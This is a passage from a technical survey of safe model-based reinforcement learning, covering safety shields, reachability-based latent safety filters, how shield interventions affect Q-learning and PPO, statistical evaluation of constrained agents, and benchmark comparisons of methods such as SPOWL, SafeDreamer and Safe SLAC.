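Dividing the risk equally among the steps is simple but very restrictive. If the total risk allowed is 5 per cent over 1,000 steps, each check can allow only 0.005 per cent. A check with 512 rollouts can't measure a risk that small, because a single unsafe rollout gives an estimate of about 0.2 per cent. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a less restrictive method, which subtracts only the risk of an immediate violation from the budget at each step and carries over the rest.

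The guarantee requires a lot of data when the agent has to learn the transition probabilities. The required number of visits to each state-action pair grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is the look-ahead and ε′ has to be smaller than the risk limit for one step. With 64 states, a look-ahead of 3 and ε′ = 0.00005, this product is about 230 billion, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. A higher risk limit per step reduces this number but gives up the guarantee for the whole episode.

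In small environments with known states, RECREG usually met the required safety probability, but it sometimes fell short in larger ones. A version built on Dreamer earned more reward than the earlier shield in Seaquest while keeping violations low. One safety rule required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Checking this rule requires memory, because the current image doesn't show how long the diver has been on board.

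### Reachability values and latent safety filters

A shield can avoid long rollouts if a critic has already learned which states are lost. Reachability methods give each state a safety margin ℓ, such as its distance from an obstacle, and learn the smallest margin that the best possible actions can maintain:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)}, with the maximum taken over all actions

In the braking example, let ℓ be the distance to the obstacle. At distance 6 and speed 3, V is 3, the distance left after immediate braking. Keeping the same speed leads to an irrecoverable state, where V is 0. A shield that checks V one step ahead can therefore reject that action in time.

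Methods usually add a discount factor γ so that the learned values converge. The discounted formula gives some weight to the current margin, so the lost state has a value of 0.04 with γ = 0.99 and 0.39 with γ = 0.9. The shield therefore needs a threshold above zero, especially if γ is low.

*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) accounts for uncertainty in the model by learning a distribution over the worst future violation. It uses the opposite sign, so a value above 0 means a violation. The shield checks the mean plus one or two standard deviations. If the mean is −0.3 metres and the standard deviation is 0.1, adding two standard deviations gives −0.1, and the shield allows the action. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the result is 0.1, and the shield intervenes.

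During training, their agent replaces an unsafe action with one from a policy trained only for safety. During evaluation, it tries mixtures of the two actions in steps of 10 per cent and uses the one closest to the original that passes the check. On four simulated control and navigation tasks, the method had fewer training violations than all seven alternatives, including SMBPO, and earned similar returns. In the navigation tasks, the method added a margin of only one standard deviation, which covers about 84 per cent of outcomes even if the predicted distribution is correct.

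*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies the idea to harms that are hard to express as a distance, such as spilling a bag's contents. A classifier learns ℓ from labelled images, and the agent learns V from imagined rollouts in a world model's latent space. At each step, the *latent safety filter* predicts the next latent state and switches to a safety policy if V is too low.

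The first test of the filter used a simulated car, for which it was possible to calculate exactly which starting states allowed the car to stay safe. In 250 such states, the filter kept the car safe in 240 using images, compared with 246 for a filter that knew the true state. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter was too cautious and treated states that required one as unsafe. A lack of examples of harm could instead make it not cautious enough.

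In another simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Each method made 50 attempts:

| Method | Safe success | Block knocked over | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Violation critic, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Violation critic, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The violation critic, of the kind Srinivasan and colleagues developed, was again very sensitive to its threshold. The latent filter did best, although the difference between 10 and 18 failures in 50 attempts could be partly due to chance. In one unsafe attempt, the filter detected the danger at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28.

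Nakamura and colleagues then tested the filter on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. The training data included 150 recordings of spills. The filter reduced the number of attempts with a spill by 63.6 per cent for a policy that often grasped the bag badly, but about a quarter of the 15 attempts still had one. A better policy spilled only one sweet in 15 attempts with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere much with safe behaviour.

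The filter protects the robot only in situations its world model represents. The ensemble in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* can flag some of the situations the model doesn't represent.

### How a shield changes what the agent learns

When a shield replaces an action, the robot executes a different action from the one the agent proposed. Off-policy methods such as deep Q-learning can learn from the executed action as usual. But if the agent stores nothing about the proposed action, that action's Q-value may stay too high, and the agent will keep proposing it.

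Suppose an agent values a dangerous short cut at 10 and a safe detour at 6. Whenever it proposes the short cut, the shield makes it follow a backup route with a return of 7:

| What the learner does with the proposed action | Learned value of the short cut | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 10 | short cut |
| Stores the backup's outcome under it | 7 | short cut |
| Gives it a value of 0 | 0 | detour |

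The second option is the relabelling that Recovery RL uses. It gives correct values for an agent with a shield, but the agent still proposes the short cut because the shield turns it into a good choice. RECREG uses the third option and also updates the value of the executed action. Its convergence proof requires non-negative rewards. If every step had a reward of −1, giving the forbidden action a value of 0 could make it look best, so the designer would have to choose a lower value.

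PPO is more sensitive to replaced actions because it assumes that the current policy chose every action in its data. Suppose that in some state the policy accelerates with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1, but the shield always replaces accelerating with braking. The agent then brakes on every visit to that state, but PPO's probability ratio still uses 0.1 as the old probability of braking, so the update gives braking ten times too much weight. If braking goes worse than the critic expected, the update makes accelerating more likely.

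Continuous actions can make the error larger. Suppose the policy draws an acceleration from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the shield replaces it with −1. The gradient of the log-probability of −1 with respect to the mean is (−1 − 1)/0.1² = −200, compared with a magnitude of about 10 for a typical sample. Clipping limits how far the policy can move but doesn't correct the direction of the update.

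Treating the shield as part of the environment corrects the ratio, because PPO then records the proposed action with its own probability, together with the reward and cost that followed. But every rejected action leads to the same backup action, so the training signal doesn't distinguish a slightly unsafe proposal from an extremely unsafe one. A small penalty for each intervention discourages both. The designer has to tune this penalty, because a large one could make the agent avoid useful actions near the shield's threshold.

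The world model must be trained on the executed action. Suppose the agent proposes accelerating towards an obstacle and the shield brakes instead. A model trained on the proposed action would predict that accelerating slows the car down. The shield would then use this prediction to approve accelerating, and the car would crash. A model-based agent with a shield should therefore store both actions and give each learner the one it needs.

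A planner has no policy that a wrong ratio could damage, but it can keep choosing plans whose first action the shield rejects, leaving the robot stuck with the backup policy. Including the shield's rule in the search avoids this. The shield should still have its own sensor or model, because if it shares the planner's world model, it is likely to approve the planner's worst mistakes.

Any trained policy can come to depend on its shield. The agent in the short-cut example has a good return and no violations, but it would enter the danger zone if the shield failed or a designer removed it. If the shield still intervenes on a large share of steps while violations fall, the shield is probably preventing the harm and the policy has learned little about avoiding it.

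## Testing the agent and comparing the families

Because a policy can come to depend on its shield, a designer should test the complete agent, including the shield, and then test the policy alone in a simulator. Each test needs suitable measures and enough episodes, and published comparisons often lack both.

### What to measure

Every test should record the return and average cost of the final policy. Cost alone is not enough, because a robot that stands still may have a cost of zero. These two numbers leave out harm during training, the worst episodes and the accuracy of the world model.

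The cost rate measures harm during training, but cautious periods can cancel out dangerous ones. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, avoids this with a measure called cumulative violation, which averages only the cost above the budget and divides the result by the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and a policy's cost is 0 for half of training and 50 for the other half. The average cost is 25, which meets the budget, but the cumulative violation is 0.5. In a task where a humanoid had to keep to a speed limit, all four methods measured this way finished within the budget, but three had exceeded it during training.

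A short test can easily miss rare disasters. The earlier robot spends one episode in 40 entirely in danger and the rest in safety, so a test of ten episodes has a 78 per cent chance of containing no bad episode. In that case, the measured mean cost would be zero instead of 25. Measuring the mean cost of the worst 5 per cent of episodes takes even more data, since 100 episodes provide only five to average.

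The designer should also compare the model's predicted total cost with the real cost of each test episode, and do this separately for the episodes with violations. If the model predicted a low cost for those episodes, a shield that relied on those predictions would probably not have intervened.

### How little a clean record proves

If each episode has an independent probability p of containing a violation, the chance of n episodes without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n:

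| Episodes, all without a violation | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each final policy on 128 episodes, but ten is common. Huang and colleagues, for example, report that SafeDreamer reached its destination in 100 per cent of tests in a driving simulator. They ran ten tests, all on the road that the agent had trained on. Ten successes in ten tests are compatible with a failure rate of 26 per cent.

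The bound applies only to the conditions in the test. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) evaluates driving agents in 50 episodes with scenarios from the training pool, and acknowledges that the results don't cover unfamiliar scenarios. Even a large test can contain few encounters with a particular hazard. If a robot comes near a staircase in 1 per cent of 3,000 clean episodes, only about 30 episodes include that hazard.

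Choosing a policy by its test results biases those results, just as choosing one by its predicted cost biases the prediction. If 20 policies each violate a constraint in 10 per cent of episodes, about seven will have no violations in ten test episodes by luck. The designer should test the chosen policy again on new episodes, and restart the count after any further training.

More test episodes improve the estimate for one trained policy, but comparing algorithms also requires several training runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their methods 20 times on eight tasks. With two runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 90 per cent of the mean on either side. This margin fell to 40 per cent with three runs and 22 per cent with five, then shrank slowly as more runs were added. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened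 to give similar results.

Even repeating the same experiment can produce a different result. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* compared five pairs of repeated runs. Returns differed by up to 47 per cent, and in four of the pairs, one run's cost was at some point in training more than twice the other's.

### SPOWL and its rivals after five million steps

Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with five other algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. TD-MPC2, the planner that SPOWL extends, ignores cost. CVPO is a model-free, off-policy method with a cost constraint. These are the results for level 1 of the Goal task with the Point and Car robots:

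| Agent | Point: return | Point: final cost | Point: training cost per 1,000 steps | Car: return | Car: final cost | Car: training cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | 26.9 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| TD-MPC2 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 51.5 | 34.8 | 51.2 | 56.3 |
| SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | 16.0 | 6.6 | 0 | 12.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, budget 2 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 22.2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 21.4 |
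| PPO-Lagrangian, budget 25 | 14.5 | 19.7 | 36.1 | 18.4 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| CPO, budget 25 | 19.2 | 31.0 | 27.5 | 21.6 | 25.6 | 32.1 |
| CVPO, budget 25 | 15.3 | 22.9 | 29.6 | 20.2 | 34.8 | 28.3 |

The comparison between SPOWL and TD-MPC2 is the most informative because the two agents share much of their design. With the Point robot, SPOWL's cost was 97 per cent lower and its return only 2 per cent lower. SPOWL lost more return on level 2, where its cost was 4.8, compared with 179 for TD-MPC2, but its return was half as high.

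SPOWL had a low final cost, but its training was not harmless. With the Point robot, its cost during training averaged about nine times its final cost and totaled roughly 66,000 units over 5 million steps.

Reducing PPO-Lagrangian's cost budget from 25 to 2 did not make it nearly safe. Its cost fell on these two tasks but stayed well above 2, and it rose on three other tasks. The model-free methods might have improved with more data, since 5 million steps is a short run for them. Tomilin and colleagues train theirs for 500 million steps.

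### Why SafeDreamer does worse here than in its own paper

In its own paper, SafeDreamer achieved nearly zero cost with good returns. The paper's main results came after only 2 million steps. Training was longer here, but that can't explain the difference, because more training would normally help.

The inputs are a more likely cause. SafeDreamer's main tests used camera images, whereas Latyshev and colleagues gave every agent body-sensor and lidar readings. Huang and colleagues did test these two tasks with lidar, but they changed the state description to make the dynamics easier to learn. If Latyshev and colleagues used the standard description, the dynamics were harder for SafeDreamer to learn than in its own lidar tests.

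Tuning may also have contributed. Huang and colleagues recommend adjusting the multiplier's starting value and the PID settings for each new task. SafeDreamer also needs episodes longer than 16 steps. The Ant robot's episodes can end sooner, so SafeDreamer could not start collecting data properly on that task, which is another sign of poor fit.

Both teams compared their own method with rivals they probably knew less well. The choice of cost budget can also favour one side. Huang and colleagues held the model-free methods to a budget of 2, which suits an agent designed for nearly zero cost, though they gave those methods larger networks to make the comparison fairer.

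The table therefore doesn't show whether SPOWL is better than SafeDreamer. It also omits the number of training runs, and SafeDreamer's cost with the Point robot varied widely, at 10.3 ± 9.5. There is stronger evidence that world models have an advantage when real data are limited. SPOWL and SafeDreamer had lower training costs than every model-free method on all five tasks with the Point and Car robots, and Huang and colleagues also found that their agent outperformed model-free methods.

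This advantage is less clear for legged robots. Latyshev and colleagues write that the model-free methods learned the Ant and Doggo tasks, but in their table these methods have returns of 0 on Doggo, compared with 19.0 for SPOWL, and at most 5.1 on Ant, compared with 38.9 for SPOWL. Several of the model-free agents also had a final cost of zero, probably because they hardly moved.

### Safe SLAC: a latent model without imagined rollouts

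A world model can help an agent that never trains on imagined experience. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) introduces Safe SLAC, an agent with a latent model trained to predict the next camera image, the reward and the cost. The agent uses this model only to infer its current state from past images and actions. A version of soft actor-critic then takes the latent state as input and learns from real steps in a replay buffer.

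Errors therefore can't build up over an imagined rollout, but an incomplete latent state can still leave the policy and the critics without information about a hazard. In the Push task, the box blocks the robot's camera, and the agent learned to stay safe but made little progress.

Bootstrapping errors also remain. Hogewind and colleagues first set the Lagrange multiplier from the cost critic's estimates, but these were too biased for the agent to learn safe policies. Standard remedies for the bias didn't help, so the team used the real cost of each training episode instead. This worked, but the result was sensitive to the multiplier's step size. On the Doggo task, the agent slightly exceeded its budget of 25, and tripling the step size made it safer but reduced its reward.

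Safe SLAC stayed within the budget on nearly all of six Safety Gym tasks and was competitive with LAMBDA, which trains on imagined rollouts. Each task had three training runs, and each evaluation used ten episodes. On level 2 of the Goal task, Safe SLAC needed about 40 per cent more real steps than LAMBDA to reach the same return, then continued to improve. On level 1, Safe SLAC took 10 hours and 14 minutes to train for 1 million steps, while LAMBDA took 13 hours and 20 minutes. Safe SLAC therefore saved computation by avoiding rollouts, but needed more real data on at least one task.

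### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reran Safe SLAC, LAMBDA and SafeDreamer on five tasks with camera images, three times each. Safe SLAC failed on two tasks and often broke the constraint. LAMBDA earned high rewards but was not safe. However, the experiment used a budget of 2 for both, while their original papers used 25. The comparison also isn't fully independent, because *PIGDreamer* introduces its own method and shares an author with SafeDreamer.

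The paper's results for its own agent, PIGDreamer, also vary between tables. On a task with the Racecar robot, one table lists a return of 18.2 and a cost of 6.8, while another lists 11.0 and 1.2. Only the second cost is within the budget of 2.

CRAX is a broader comparison, although it includes no world models. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe methods on eight tasks, each at three difficulty levels, with ten training runs per method and a cost budget of 25. No method was best in all 24 cases. P3O, which increases its penalty on cost when the agent breaks the constraint, had the highest return among safe agents in eight cases but met the budget in only 71 per cent of the 24. PPO-Lagrangian met it in 96 per cent but had the highest return in only two cases.

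One ordinary setting could change the ranking. In a task where the robot pushes a block, reducing PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised three methods' returns from 25–34 to about 81, and they overtook FOCOPS. Narrowly beating another method at its default settings is therefore weak evidence that a method handles constraints better.

### The three families side by side

The table compares typical versions of each family. Many agents combine them, so a planner with a critic also has the critic's weaknesses.

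| | Value-based learning | Policy gradients | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data needed | Moderate, because the agent reuses old steps | High, unless a world model supplies most of the steps | Often low when the dynamics are easy to learn |
| Computation per action | One network evaluation | One network evaluation | Up to tens of thousands of model predictions |
| Risk of divergence | Highest, especially with old data and little coverage of the current policy's actions | Lower for the policy, but its critics can diverge | None in the search itself, but a critic at the end of the plan can diverge |
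| How the constraint enters | A filter on actions, or a weighted cost subtracted from each value | A multiplier, barrier or limit on each policy update | The planner rejects sequences whose predicted cost is too high |
| Where model error enters | In imagined training targets, from which it spreads to earlier states | In imagined returns and costs, which gradually change the policy | In the comparison of plans, which affects the next action |
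| What to watch | Impossible value estimates and underestimated cost near hazards | Real cost against imagined cost, and swings in the multiplier | Real cost of the chosen plans, and how often no plan meets the limit |

The entries for value-based learning have the least direct support, because few studies of safe world models use plain deep Q-learning. The overview in the SafeDreamer paper (Huang et al.) lists eight earlier methods, and none uses plain deep Q-learning. Most benchmark robots have continuous controls, and dividing these into discrete settings quickly becomes impractical. With only three settings for each of Doggo's twelve controls, a Q-network would have to compare 531,441 actions.

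Soft actor-critic, which can handle continuous controls, is a partial substitute. On four CRAX tasks, a version with a Lagrange multiplier always stayed within the budget. It got more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on two tasks and less on the other two, so neither approach was clearly better.

The need for real data matters much less when the designer has a fast and accurate simulator. On one CRAX task with a simple arm, PPO completed 500 million steps in 13 minutes. In the *PIGDreamer* experiments, SafeDreamer took about 28 hours for 2 million training steps. SafeDreamer had to process camera images, so the tasks aren't equivalent, but the difference in speed is a good reason to try a model-free method first when simulated experience is quick to generate and the inputs are simple.

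### A discrete task with a few clear hazards

Deep Q-learning is a sensible choice for a warehouse cart that can brake, keep its speed or accelerate, and that must never hit a shelf or go over the edge of a loading dock. The positions of the shelves and the edge are known. There are only three actions to compare, and a filter can easily enforce a hard limit.

The cart can learn its dynamics on an open floor, while an engineer supplies the positions of the hazards. If the cart can always stop within three steps, the filter can check every three-step sequence of actions. This takes 39 predictions with one network, or 195 with an ensemble of five. If stopping takes ten steps, checking every sequence takes about 89,000 predictions per network, while checking each possible next action followed by full braking takes only 30.

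The filter should treat an action as unsafe if any network predicts a violation, and the cart should brake if no action passes. The Q-learning target should use the same filter, double Q-learning and a target network.

If the requirement were a limit on an average, such as average energy use, PPO-Lagrangian would be a simpler choice because it can randomise between actions. In either case, showing that fewer than one episode in 1,000 contains a violation takes about 3,000 episodes without one, with approaches to the shelves and the dock counted separately.

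### A robot with a camera

Plain deep Q-learning is a poor fit for a wheeled robot that moves among furniture and people using a camera and continuous motor controls. The robot needs memory, because a person can walk behind a cabinet and reappear.

A reasonable starting point is a recurrent latent model that learns to reconstruct images and predict cost, with a constrained policy trained on short imagined rollouts. The designer should adjust the Lagrange multiplier using the cost measured in real episodes. If the imagined costs are unreliable, the designer can keep the latent state and train on real steps, as Safe SLAC does, although this may need more data.

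Fast simulation may not remove the need for a good model of the scene. Tomilin and colleagues tried four model-free methods with camera images, and on five of the eight CRAX tasks none of them learned a meaningful policy. They didn't test world models, so it's unclear whether those would have succeeded.

A simulator can also help by providing the exact positions of hazards. *PIGDreamer* gives this information to the critics and cost predictor during training, while the deployed policy uses only images. On three tasks with legged robots, this raised the average return from 4.5 to 10.7, with little change in cost and 28 per cent more training time. In a task with moving obstacles, the extra information brought no improvement.

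Planning at decision time could help the robot react to people, if its computer is fast enough. Otherwise, the trained policy can act without planning, alongside a shield that uses a separate distance sensor.

Tests on the real robot will be slow. If an episode takes two minutes, 300 episodes take 10 hours and 3,000 take 100 hours. The designer can run most tests in a simulator and use the real ones to check whether the simulator predicts costs accurately. Until the robot has completed enough real episodes, it should move slowly enough for the distance sensor to stop it in time.
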